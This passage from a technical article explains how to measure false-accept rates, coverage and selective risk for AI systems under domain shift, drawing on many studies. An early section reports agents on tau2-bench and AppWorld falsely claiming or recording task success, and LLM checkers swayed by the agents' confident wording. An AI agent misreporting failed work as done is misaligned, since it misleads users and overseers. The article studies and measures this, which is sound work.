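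|---|---|---|
| Claimed success | 616 | 36% |
| Admitted failure or handed over | 753 | 44% |
| Unclear | 361 | 21% |

The false-accept rate is 36%, or 56% if every unclear message is counted as a claim of success. Human readers agreed with the automatic labels on 91.5% of 200 sampled messages that the program had labelled as either claiming success or not.

The selective risk is low because most runs succeeded. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims would be false. With the same false-accept rate but a success rate of 30%, about 45% of the claims would be false.

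The rate also varied widely between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before replying. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the requested action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. Across domains, the rate was 45–48% for the airline and the shop but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This check may explain the difference, but Advani cautions that only one domain had it, with 15 false successes.

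The other collection comes from AppWorld, where agents do tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments. When an agent finishes, it records in a database whether it succeeded or failed, so nobody has to interpret a message. All 1,879 runs that Advani analysed failed, but the agents recorded success in 1,425 of them, a false-accept rate of 75.8%. The set contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate selective risk.

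The false-accept rate also depends on which runs Advani included. Advani left out two of the four agent designs as uninformative because they always recorded success when they finished, which makes both their false-accept and true-accept rates 100% on finished runs. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs that stopped without recording any status. Counting such runs as declines would have lowered the false-accept rate.

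Advani tested whether a second language model could catch agents' false claims of success on tau2-bench. If a human reviewed only the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious, they would see 13% of the false successes using the best language-model checker. They would see 72% using a much simpler program trained on the words that appear in successful and falsely successful runs. If all other runs were accepted, the checkers' own false-accept rates would be 87% and 28%. The language models tended to treat confident language in the agent's last message as evidence that the task was complete, and such language is common in falsely successful runs.

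### Other names for the same rates

Many fields use these three quantities under different names. The table assumes that "positive" means accepted.

| Field | α | β | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | false-positive rate | true-positive rate, or recall | 1 − precision |
| Medical testing | 1 − specificity | sensitivity | 1 − positive predictive value |
| Signal detection | false-alarm rate | hit rate | no standard name |
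| Identity verification | false accept rate | 1 − false reject rate | no standard name |

The assumption about "positive" often fails for checkers. A tool that looks for invented references usually treats a flagged reference as a positive, so an invented reference that the tool accepts is a false *negative*. The tool's false-positive rate is the share of genuine references it wrongly flags, which is 1 − β. Identity verification also distinguishes the false accept rate from the false *match* rate, which counts single comparisons. The two may differ because one login attempt can involve several comparisons.

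Studies of language models use other terms. Tekin uses "false-positive rate" for the share of no-answer questions that the model answers, and Setiawan calls the equivalent "Hallucination-when-Should-Abstain". "Hallucination rate" and "error rate" can refer to either α or R, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing two figures.

### False claims about whole domains

A system can also make a false claim about a domain as a whole. To test this, an evaluator sets a bar in advance, such as 80% accuracy, and asks the system whether it is competent in each domain. The domain-level false-accept rate is the share of the domains below the bar in which the system says it is competent.

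Suppose a system meets the required accuracy in six of ten areas of law. It declares itself competent in those six and also in maritime law, where its accuracy is 55%. It has wrongly claimed one of the four areas where it falls short, so its domain-level false-accept rate is 25%. It has claimed seven of the ten areas overall, so its domain-level coverage is 70%.

The evaluator has to say whether the bar applies to base accuracy or to accuracy on the questions the system accepts. With a bar of 80%, the contract-law system's claim to be competent is false if the bar applies to base accuracy (75%) but true if it applies to accuracy on accepted questions (90%). Base accuracy is stricter and prevents a system from qualifying by answering only a few easy questions.

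The false-accept rate for items can be low where the system's claim about the domain is false, and high where the claim is true. In maritime law, for example, the system might falsely claim competence but decline nearly every question it would get wrong, which keeps its item-level rate low. In tax law, it might be 85% accurate, which makes its claim true, but still answer every question it gets wrong, so its item-level rate would be 100%.

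Domain-level rates are also much harder to measure, because each domain counts only once. With four domains below the bar, changing one declaration moves the rate by 25 percentage points. The evaluator also may not know which domains are below the bar. Tekin notes that 27 successes in 30 trials give an estimate of 90% but a 95% interval of about 74% to 97%. If the bar is 80%, a domain with that result could be above or below it.

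Large benchmarks have the same difficulty once an evaluator divides them by subject. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their 6,000 questions, or about 14 for each of the 42 topics, and they warn that this set is too small to judge a model on any one domain or topic.

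## Held-out domains, and what happens there to an acceptance threshold

An evaluator can hold out items or whole domains. To hold out items, the evaluator might shuffle 1,000 contract-law questions, use 800 to build the system and set its threshold, and test it on the other 200. To hold out a domain, the evaluator might build the system on contract, tax and patent law and test it on maritime law. Only the second test gives much evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar material. The 200 contract-law questions are new to the system, but they have roughly the same mix of topics, difficulty and phrasing as the 800, so a threshold that works on one set will usually work on the other.

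The two kinds of test can give very different results. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared methods that predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, as a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. When they split the data at random, the ranges from the conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on each of seven datasets. They then tested conditions outside the training data, such as older concrete and faster ships. The 11 methods that always gave a range now contained the true value, on average, between 40% and 75% of the time, depending on the method.

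An evaluator of a language model can hold a domain out of only the steps they control, because the model's pretraining data may include the same questions.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

Most benchmarks have only a handful of domains, so researchers let each one take a turn as the held-out domain:

1. Fix the list of domains and decide which items belong to each.
2. Set one domain aside. The others are the home domains.
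3. Build the system on the home domains. This includes choosing its prompt, its settings and its confidence score.
4. Set the acceptance threshold on home items that played no part in training, using a rule chosen beforehand, such as "accept 95% of home items".
5. Run the system on the held-out domain with that threshold and record which items it accepts. Make it answer the declined items too.
6. Mark the answers, then calculate coverage and the false-accept rate.
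7. Repeat with another domain set aside, and report each domain separately.

The evaluator has to finish step 4 before seeing any label from the held-out domain. Suppose a threshold of 0.80 accepts 40 of 100 maritime-law questions, and 12 of those answers are wrong. With the labels, the evaluator can see that a threshold of 0.93 would have accepted 15 questions with one error. Reporting the result for 0.93 lowers the reported selective risk from 30% to 7%, but the evaluator could not have known to choose 0.93 without marking the maritime-law answers. Trying several confidence scores on the held-out domain and reporting the best one causes the same problem, though it's harder to notice.

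If the evaluator keeps the new threshold, maritime law becomes a home domain, and testing the system on unfamiliar material again requires another domain.

The results for different domains aren't fully independent. With six domains, any two rounds share four of their five home domains, so a quirk in one domain can affect most of the results.

### Image classifiers in new domains

In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on image classifiers, at a larger scale than any earlier work they had found. They used six image collections to make 32 tasks, each with a different held-out domain. In one task, the classifiers learned from photographs, artworks and sketches and then classified cartoons. The team trained nine classifiers for each task and tried nine confidence scores on each classifier, for a total of 2,592 experiments.

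Each threshold was set to accept 95% of the validation images from the home domain. If nothing important changed in the new domain, coverage there would also be about 95%.

The table compares two of the nine scores. Softmax is the largest value in the classifier's output layer. Deep-KNN measures how close an image is to the nearest training images in the classifier's internal representation. "Accuracy gap" is accuracy on accepted images minus accuracy on all home images, in percentage points. All figures are medians over classifiers and held-out domains.

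| Image collection | Softmax coverage | Softmax accuracy gap | Deep-KNN coverage | Deep-KNN accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84% | −4 | 66% | 0 |
| OfficeHome | 84% | −12 | 82% | −13 |
| VLCS | 93% | −10 | 87% | −9 |
| TerraIncognita | 85% | −38 | 37% | −8 |
| DomainNet | 94% | −8 | 85% | −6 |
| SVIRO | 60% | 0 | 28% | 0 |

The largest gap is on TerraIncognita, a set of wild animal photographs taken by automatic cameras in different places. With the softmax score, the classifiers still accepted 85% of the images from a new place, but their accuracy on those images was 38 points lower than in familiar places. With Deep-KNN, they accepted 37% and their accuracy was 8 points lower.

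Müller and colleagues don't report false-accept rates, but their medians allow a rough estimate. Accuracy on all the new TerraIncognita images was about 40 percentage points lower than on the training domains. If accuracy on the training domains was between 80% and 100%, classifiers using softmax accepted about 77–80% of the images they would get wrong, and those using Deep-KNN accepted about 7–17%. But the classifiers using Deep-KNN also declined about 33–43% of the images they would get right. The estimates are rough because the medians for coverage and accuracy need not come from the same classifier.

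Coverage needs no labels, so the owner of a deployed system can monitor it for signs of trouble. An owner would easily notice the fall from 95% to 37% with Deep-KNN, but might dismiss the fall to 85% with softmax, even though accuracy had collapsed. But a large fall doesn't prove that the system has become unreliable. On SVIRO, a collection of car interiors, the Deep-KNN threshold accepted only 28% of images and the softmax threshold 60%, yet median accuracy on accepted images matched the home level for both.

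The medians also don't show how widely results varied between held-out domains. On DomainNet, the median accuracy gap for Deep-KNN was −6, but the 90% interval ran from −50 to +7.

The scores still ranked images sensibly in the new domains. Accuracy generally fell as the researchers loosened the threshold and accepted more images. But a score that had meant a low error rate in the original domain could mean a much higher one in a new domain, and the designer couldn't tell how much higher without labels from that domain.

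Müller and colleagues tried to fix this by using home data to convert each score into a probability of error. They accepted only images whose estimated probability of error was no higher than the classifier's overall error rate at home. With ViM, a score that uses the classifier's internal representation as well as its output layer, accuracy on accepted images usually reached at least the home level, but coverage was low. Using a score based only on the output layer raised coverage, but accuracy often fell below the home level, including on TerraIncognita. They call the approach tentative because it still failed in some domains.

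Six of the nine classifiers were trained with methods designed for new domains, but none of the six was consistently more accurate on accepted images than a classifier with standard training.

The researchers also mixed in images of objects from none of the classes the classifier was trained on, so accepting any of these images was a false accept. ViM excluded them best, and scores based on the output layer did less well. This result is probably the stronger argument for measuring distance from the training data, because the two kinds of score were often close on ordinary images.

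### Moving a threshold between tasks

Later studies have examined similar questions in language models. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tests models that choose from a list of options sent with each request, such as possible topics for a news article. If the right option is missing, the model should answer "none".

In this benchmark, a model should decline only the items whose correct option is missing, so its false-accept rate is 100% minus the percentage of those items it declines.

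Two of the models, Laya and Jev, give a probability that the answer is "none" and decline to answer if it exceeds a threshold. For each of four tasks, the researchers took 80 pairs of examples, with the right option present in one example of each pair and missing from the other. They chose the threshold that rejected the most examples with the right option missing while rejecting at most 5% of those with it present. They then used each task's threshold on the other three tasks, which gave 12 transfers per model.

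For each model, the threshold rejected more than 5% of valid inputs in the new task in six of the 12 transfers. One of the four tasks, TREC, had no test examples for one of its classes. Without TREC, the count is three of six transfers for each model.

| Model | Source of threshold | Task tested | False-accept rate | Valid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | DBpedia | Emotion | 7.8% | 69.3% |
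| Jev | Emotion | any of the other three | 100% | 0% |
| Jev | AG News | AG News | 17.5% | 3.3% |
| Laya | AG News | TREC | 1.3% | 66.7% |

The DBpedia task is to identify what kind of thing an encyclopedia entry describes, and the Emotion task is to identify which feeling a short text expresses. Jev's DBpedia threshold was 0.06, so it declined to answer whenever it gave "none" a probability above 6%. This threshold did not transfer well to Emotion, where it caught 92.2% of missing answers but also rejected more than two-thirds of the valid texts.

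Jev's threshold on Emotion was 1.00. A probability can't exceed 1, so Jev never rejected a text, and its coverage and false-accept rate were both 100%. Both failures probably occurred because Jev assigns "none" much higher probabilities on Emotion than on DBpedia, even when the right option is present. If so, any lower threshold on Emotion would have rejected too many valid texts, so the rule for choosing a threshold set it to 1.00.

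With 80 labelled pairs from AG News, the researchers could choose a threshold that worked reasonably well there, as the third row shows. But local labels didn't always keep false rejects within the 5% limit. On DBpedia, both models exceeded it even with thresholds chosen on DBpedia.

A model's behaviour can also change a lot when only the number of options changes. In another experiment, models matched customer requests to intents, such as checking a balance. For each request, a search program picked the two, five or ten most likely of 150 intents as the options. The models could also answer "none" directly, with no separate acceptance threshold. The false-accept rates below come from 100 requests that matched none of the 150 intents.

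| Options offered | Laya: false accepts / valid requests rejected | Jev: false accepts / valid requests rejected | Qwen2.5-7B: false accepts / valid requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% / 15.2% | 16% / 3.3% | 15% / 6.3% |
| 5 | 8% / 30.4% | 23% / 4.2% | 33% / 2.8% |
| 10 | 1% / 48.8% | 25% / 3.1% | 37% / 2.4% |

(The Qwen false-accept rates are upper limits, because the benchmark keeps failed responses in the denominator without counting them as rejections.)

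With two options, the three models have similar false-accept rates. With ten options, Laya accepts only one of the 100 unsupported requests but rejects nearly half the valid ones, while Jev and Qwen reject few valid requests but accept many more unsupported ones than Laya does. Testing with two options alone would have given little reason to expect these differences.

When the search program listed ten options instead of two, the share of valid requests for which it included the right intent rose from 89.7% to 98.3%. But the share of all valid requests for which the right intent was on the list and Laya accepted the request fell from 76% to 50%.

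The false-accept rate also depends on why the right answer is missing. With five options, Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported requests. It accepted 36% of ordinary requests whose right intent had been removed from the list. Qwen's rate rose from at most 33% to at most 55%. One plausible reason is that an ordinary request often resembles several supported intents, so a wrong option can look acceptable.

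The benchmark covers one version of each model, and some of its samples are small. With ten options, for instance, the search program left out the right intent for only five valid requests, which is too few to estimate a false-accept rate for such misses.

### Domains with few answers worth accepting

An acceptance threshold can't select good answers if the system produces hardly any. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to find the names of people, organisations and places in US company filings. They chose all settings using the filings, then tested the models on financial news and general-topic tweets.

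The main model, with half a billion parameters, made an error in 34.3% of sentences from filings. When it answered only the 40% of sentences in which it was most confident, fewer than 2% contained an error. On news, the error rate was 58.8% for all sentences and about 15–25% for the small share in which the model was most confident, so declining to answer the rest still helped. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the five confidence scores could be used to pick out a usefully large group of reliable answers.

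The drop in base accuracy explains much of this failure. On filings, the model accepted about 60% of the sentences it would get right and at most 2.3% of those it would get wrong. If both rates had stayed the same on tweets, where it would get only about 5% of sentences right, about 43% of the accepted sentences would have contained an error. To reduce that to 10%, the model would have had to accept sentences it would get right at 171 times the rate of those it would get wrong, compared with about 26 times on filings.

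The confidence scores also got worse on tweets. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a correct extraction scored higher than an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. The best score on filings was the average probability of the model's whole output, which ranked the pair correctly 84% of the time on filings but only 63% on tweets. A score based only on the words of the extracted name fell less, from 80% to 72%, so it was the better of the two on tweets.

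The researchers think the output format explains this. The model returns its answers in a fixed structure of brackets and labels, and once it has learned that structure, it assigns those symbols a probability near 1 in any domain. These symbols make up most of the output, so the average probability stays high even when the name is wrong.

Another common check is to run the model several times and see whether it gives the same answer. On news and tweets, the answers with the highest agreement were less reliable than those with somewhat lower agreement, the reverse of the usual pattern. On tweets, the model kept wrongly extracting prominent capitalised words as people or organisations, so agreement between runs reflected only a repeated mistake.

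The tweets were a deliberately extreme test, since they weren't about finance and the model had learned from only about 1,000 sentences. A version three times as large still made errors in 86% of the tweets. The study reports error rates for fixed shares of each test set, such as the most confident 40%, so it doesn't show how a threshold carried over from filings would perform.

Base rates can also make a threshold seem to transfer when it hasn't. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods for detecting false answers from small language models. It set each threshold on one of three question sets and tested it on all three. The models' answers were wrong 93% of the time on scientific questions, 74% on open-domain questions and 2.5% on commonsense questions.

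Cherif reports F1 scores for flagging wrong answers. Thresholds from the scientific questions scored 0.82 on the open-domain questions but 0.06 on the commonsense ones. A checker that flagged every answer would have scored 0.85 and 0.05, so the 0.82 is no evidence that the thresholds transferred. The 0.06 is weak evidence either way, because the commonsense set contained only five wrong answers. Coverage and the false-accept rate would have distinguished the thresholds from a checker that flags everything, because that checker has zero coverage.

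### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Some methods for setting a threshold come with a guarantee about the error rate. In conformal risk control, a designer marks a set of calibration items as right or wrong, counts the errors among those a given threshold would accept, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If a threshold accepts 100 calibration items and five are wrong, the upper limit on the true rate at 90% confidence is about 9.1%, so the threshold meets a 10% target. With six wrong, the limit is about 10.3%, and the threshold fails. The designer uses the loosest threshold that passes.

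This guarantee limits selective risk, not the false-accept rate. A system that gets 95% of items right could meet a 10% limit while accepting every answer, including the wrong ones.

The calculation treats the calibration errors as a fair sample of future errors, which requires the calibration and test items to be *exchangeable*. Items are exchangeable if every ordering of the combined set is equally likely, so knowing an item's position doesn't help predict what kind of item it is. Randomly splitting 1,000 contract-law questions into calibration and test sets meets this requirement. The guarantee no longer applies if the system is calibrated on contract law and tested on maritime law, because those items are not exchangeable.

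A calibrated threshold can fail to limit errors even when only the mix of familiar items changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated a standard version of the method so that the error rate had at most a 5% chance of exceeding 10%. When they changed the proportions of easy and hard questions, the error rate exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. Their own method limits the error rate in each group of questions. It helps if the groups are known in advance and each has enough calibration items, but a held-out domain does not meet these conditions.

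Other methods replace exchangeability with different assumptions. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration items that resemble those in the new domain. If maritime law has more long questions than contract law, for example, long contract-law questions count for more. The designer needs to know, or estimate from unlabelled items, how much more common each kind of item is in the new domain. The calibration set must also contain every kind of item that occurs there. The relation between question and answer must stay the same too, because reweighting can't correct for questions that maritime law answers differently.

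Lawal and colleagues tested a weighted method on their engineering data. Outside the training conditions, it gave no useful range for 85% of test points on average. For most of the remaining points, the ranges contained the true value about as often as promised, but on concrete only 67% of the few useful ranges did. The method gave so few useful ranges because too few calibration points resembled the new ones. Better estimates of the weights wouldn't have helped much, since it failed to give a useful range just as often when the researchers supplied the exact weights.

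Another approach bounds how much reliability can fall, based on how far the new data differ from the old. It does not require an exact description of the change, but the bound is useful only if there is good reason to think the difference is small.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas in a system for language models that choose from a list. Its risk score estimates the chance of error from signals such as the model's highest probability, the margin between that and the next-highest, and the number of options. They set one threshold on home data and another on two extra tasks that stood in for unfamiliar material. The system uses the stricter threshold for inputs that look unfamiliar. Its guarantee covers only domains whose calibration and test items are exchangeable, and they state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen changes. For those,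 they counted how often the error rate exceeded its target.

The count covers 27 tests for each of two models, from nine changed test sets and three training runs. The target was an error rate of at most 10% on accepted items. The table compares the paper's system with a threshold on the model's highest probability, and with a variant that applies the stricter threshold to every input.

| Rule | Smaller model: tests over target | Smaller model: coverage | Larger model: tests over target | Larger model: coverage |
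|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV, stricter threshold throughout | 3 of 27 | 33% | 2 of 27 | 53% |

The better risk score helped the smaller model considerably. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the highest probability doesn't transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options, which fits how Laya, Jev and Qwen changed with longer lists. For the larger model, SHIFT-JEV did no better than the simple rule, and five of its six failures came from one of the three training runs. Applying the stricter threshold throughout gave the fewest failures, but the researchers found this rule after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

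They also acknowledge that they changed the design after earlier runs on the same benchmark exposed two faults in it. They repeated the experiments with newly trained models and larger test sets, but their knowledge of the benchmark had already shaped the system, so the test sets are less thoroughly held out than those in the leave-one-domain-out procedure.

With a stricter 5% target, SHIFT-JEV recorded no failures for either model, but it accepted none of the smaller model's answers on the changed test sets and only 1.4% of the larger model's. In five of the six training runs, no threshold passed the calibration test, so the system declined everything. The calibration sets were so small that a threshold could pass only if the observed error rate was below about 2–3%.

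One test set measures the false-accept rate directly. The researchers removed the right option from each list without offering "none", so every answer was wrong and the system should have declined every item. It accepted about 60% of them with the smaller model and 59% with the larger one. For the larger model, the rate ranged from 28% to 86% across training runs. An error limit calibrated on lists that contain the right answer does little to prevent false accepts when the answer is missing.

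Zheng and colleagues recommended checking for a change of domain before using any threshold, but didn't build such a check. Saeed and colleagues tested several, none of which needed labels. Checks based on distance from the home data or on the risk score detected a complete change of subject in at least 97% of simulated streams, usually within about 13 items. But they almost never detected a change in only the frequencies of the right answers, such as when one news topic became far more common. A simple comparison of how often the model chose each option detected 95–99% of these cases, after about 36 items.

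Knowing that the domain has changed doesn't tell the designer what threshold to use. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the larger model exceeded the 10% error target in every simulated stream with an ordinary threshold. Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm still left 84% of streams above the target.

Labels from the new domain help more, although the domain is then no longer held out. Saeed and colleagues trained the smaller model on 300 labelled items from each of three new tasks and used 160 more from each to set a threshold. On customer requests, it then accepted 44.5% of test items with an error rate of 4.5%. On a banking task with 77 options, it still declined every item. On financial news, it accepted about five of 400 items and got two of them wrong.

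## How much testing a claim of zero false accepts needs

Selective risk depends on base accuracy, p, which a system's designer rarely knows in a new domain. Where p is very low, as it was for the models Zheng and colleagues tried on tweets, even a small false-accept rate can mean that many of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the contract-law system improved until it accepted only 1% of the items it would get wrong, and still accepted 60% of those it would get right.

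| Base accuracy (p) | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 13% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 94% |

In the last row, the system accepts about one item in 95, and nearly all of what it accepts is wrong. As p approaches zero, selective risk approaches 100% for any α above zero. Halving α only means that p has to be about half as large to produce the same selective risk.

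If α is exactly zero, every accepted answer is right, so the designer doesn't need to know p. Whether a useful system can reach zero is a separate question, and no test of practical size can confirm that one has, because a system that accepts one bad item in a million will almost always pass.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose an evaluator gives a system n items that it should decline, and it declines them all. If its true false-accept rate is α and the items are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − α)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of α at which that chance falls to 5%:

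(1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05, so α = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true false-accept rate were above the bound, a test would produce zero false accepts less than 5% of the time. For small α, the natural logarithm of 1 − α is close to −α, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

| Items that should be declined, all declined | Exact bound on α | Rule of three | Chance that a system with α = 1% passes |
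|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications, or who haven't yet seen a disastrous one, for series of more than 30 patients. The certification rules for identity verification in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) have also included a "Rule of 3" section since at least 2017.

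Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as many items, so a small test set can support only a loose bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the calculation to eight test suites that developers use to support claims about the safety of language models. The largest had 2,100 items. A model that produced a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass a test of that size 12% of the time and a test with 520 prompts 59% of the time.

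A test with no failures is easy to report properly. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates written requirements into a formal modelling language and revises each draft until it conforms to the rules. All 604 test cases eventually conformed. The paper converts this into an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate and limits the claim to the mixture of four language models it tested. Even that bound may be too low. If the 604 cases were 151 prompts run on each of the four models, which would fit the total, and models tend to fail on the same prompts, the bound is closer to 2%.

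### Which items count towards n

Only questions that the system should decline count towards the bound on its false-accept rate. The contract-law system would get 25 of its 100 questions wrong. If it had declined all 25, the bound would be 11%, rather than the 3% calculated by counting all 100 questions. For a stronger system that would get only five questions wrong, the bound would be 45% even if it declined all five. An evaluator would need about 6,000 questions to collect 300 that this stronger system should decline.

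The same clean test supports two other claims. The system accepted no wrong answers on the 100 questions, so accepted wrong answers make up at most 3% of all questions. If it accepted 45 of the questions and got them all right, its selective risk is at most 6.4%. Both limits hold only at the system's base accuracy in contract law, so they don't carry over to maritime law.

Evaluators who have too few bad items to test a checker can make their own. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (Jo, 2026) describes a system in which a large language model reads documents in advance and stores answers for a much smaller model to deliver later on a laptop. A verification gate checks each answer against its source before it enters the store. In Jo's test on 16 labelled answers, the gate admitted all six that were supported by their sources and blocked all ten that had been deliberately corrupted.

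With n = 10, the upper bound on the gate's false-accept rate is 26%. For scale, the main store has 563 entries. If a model proposed 600 answers and 60 were wrong, a gate with that rate would admit about 16 of the wrong ones. The six admitted answers are even weaker evidence about the true-accept rate, which could be as low as 61%. Jo also ran eight passages from real documents through the system, and the gate approved all eight resulting answers. These don't count toward n because none was known to be bad.

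The ten corrupted answers covered five kinds of fault, including invented facts, wrong numbers and reversed logic, so there were about two of each on average. Jo calls the errors relatively explicit, expects subtler ones to get through more often, and concludes only that the gate works at its current setting. That seems right. The paper's abstract reports the perfect score accurately, but a reader who sees "blocked all ten" without the bound could easily think the result shows much more.

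*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose from a list of options, uses a scheme that would handle such results well. It compares each promised limit with a two-sided 95% interval for the actual rate. The promise is "kept" if the whole interval is within the limit, "broken" if it is all above the limit, and "undetermined" otherwise. If Jo had promised a false-accept rate of at most 5%, ten items with no false accepts would leave the promise undetermined, since the interval runs from 0% to 31%. Jo would need 72 such items for the promise to count as kept.

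### Items that fail together

The bound assumes that items are independent, but items from one domain often share whatever makes a system fail, such as an unfamiliar term or a misleading format. The hundredth item from a domain therefore usually adds less information than the first.

The usual correction is to divide the number of items by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per domain and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same domain. The correlation is 0 if one item's outcome doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all items in a domain have the same outcome. The result is the effective sample size. With ten domains of 100 items each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 items are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. Putting 92 into the exact formula gives a bound of 3.2%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent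 items.

Kaur warns against that last step because the design effect describes how much an estimate varies, which doesn't determine the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly, for instance with a beta-binomial model, in which each domain's false-accept rate is drawn from a beta distribution. The table gives both bounds for ten clean domains of 100 items.

| Correlation within domains | Effective sample size | Bound from effective size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
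|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 503 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

The shortcut is too cautious in the middle rows, though the beta-binomial figures depend on an assumption about how rates vary between domains. At a correlation of 0.1, both bounds are at least four times the bound calculated from the raw count.

An evaluator can't tell from a clean test which row applies. If the system declined every item, the outcomes don't vary, so the evaluator can't estimate a correlation from them. The evaluator has to take a value from another source, such as the pattern of false accepts in the home domains, or assume a high one to be safe.

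The calculation also has to use the right correlation, which may not be the correlation between scores. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studied thresholds set from grouped data, such as a test score that 90% of pupils fall below, estimated from a few classrooms. For these thresholds, the relevant correlation is between outcomes, meaning which side of the threshold each member of a group falls on. In Noonan's simplest example, each group has two members. Half the time they have the same score, and half the time their scores are mirror images, so that a high one goes with a low one. The scores have zero correlation overall, but for a threshold at the 90th percentile, the correlation between outcomes is 0.44. As a result, the share of the population below the estimated threshold varies 44% more (in variance) than it would with independent data.

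The effective sample size can change with the threshold too. In a document collection that Noonan analysed, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. A correlation measured at one acceptance threshold may therefore be wrong for a stricter one.

Uneven domain sizes reduce the effective sample size further, because the average size in the formula gives more weight to large domains. If one domain supplies 910 of the 1,000 items and nine others supply ten each, a correlation of 0.1 leaves an effective sample size of about 12.

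### From ten domains to the next one

This correction is needed only if the claim extends to domains outside the test. For the ten tested domains alone, 0.3% is a valid bound on the average false-accept rate, as long as the items within each domain are an independent random sample.

As Kaur points out, a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the failure rate on another unless there is a reason to link the two. All the failures could lie in a region that the test rarely samples. Sampling domains at random would provide a link. An evaluator who draws 20 domains at random from a defined list and finds no false accept in any of them can treat each domain as a single trial. The exact formula with n = 20 then shows that as many as 14% of the domains on the list could still produce a false accept in a test of the same size. Reducing this to 5% takes 59 clean domains, and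 reducing it to 1% takes 299.

Adding items to the existing 20 domains makes the test of each domain stricter, so a clean result means more, but it doesn't improve the 14% because there are still only 20 trials.

The best guess at the risk of a false accept is lower than the bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a method of software development that has succeeded every time so far. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after n successes in n attempts the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 domains without a false accept, this is 21/22, so the chance that the next domain produces one is about 4.5%.

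Which of the two figures to use depends on the purpose. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious 95% bounds, and priors chosen to express ignorance, can backfire when people base later decisions on the results, and recommends being "candid" about prior knowledge instead. A firm that planned its human review assuming that 14% of new domains would go wrong might well waste money. But the 4.5% figure may be too low. Littlewood and Strigini thought their formula was probably optimistic, because the next project may not resemble the earlier ones. New domains may likewise not resemble the tested ones, which evaluators often choose because answers are available rather than at random.

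### Choosing the unit

Overcounting is especially easy when test items are made by combining a smaller set of questions or documents. An evaluator might test a checker by matching each of 50 questions with the answers to the other 49, which produces 2,450 wrong pairings. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.12% if these pairings were independent, but they share only 50 questions, and a single vague one could cause dozens of false accepts. Similarly, Tekin's 2,938 questions without an answer came from only 102 contracts.

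Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, measured how serious this problem is for systems that decide whether two images show the same thing, such as the same product or landmark, by comparing a similarity score with a threshold. To set the threshold, designers usually collect images of m different things, which Khazem calls identities, and score every pair. A thousand identities make 499,500 pairs, none of which should match. But each identity appears in 999 of those pairs, and some identities, known as hubs, resemble many others.

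One standard method treats the pairs as independent and chooses a threshold that should keep the false-accept rate within its target for 95% of calibration sets. The median share of calibration sets that missed the target, across experiments, was 8% with 30 identities or fewer and 42% with 3,000 or more, where the worst case was 55%. The method became less reliable with more data because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of identities, so the precision it calculates improves much faster than its real precision.

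Khazem also proved that when hubs are possible, no threshold set from calibration data alone can be relied on to accept pairs at false-accept rates far below about 1/m. With 1,000 identities, one of the study's two valid threshold rules can't accept any pairs at targets below 0.2%, and the other can't accept any below 0.4%. Khazem's alternative, COVE, compares both images in a new pair with the calibration images before accepting the pair. It can accept pairs at targets as low as about 0.0002%, and its measured false-accept rates closely matched their theoretical levels.

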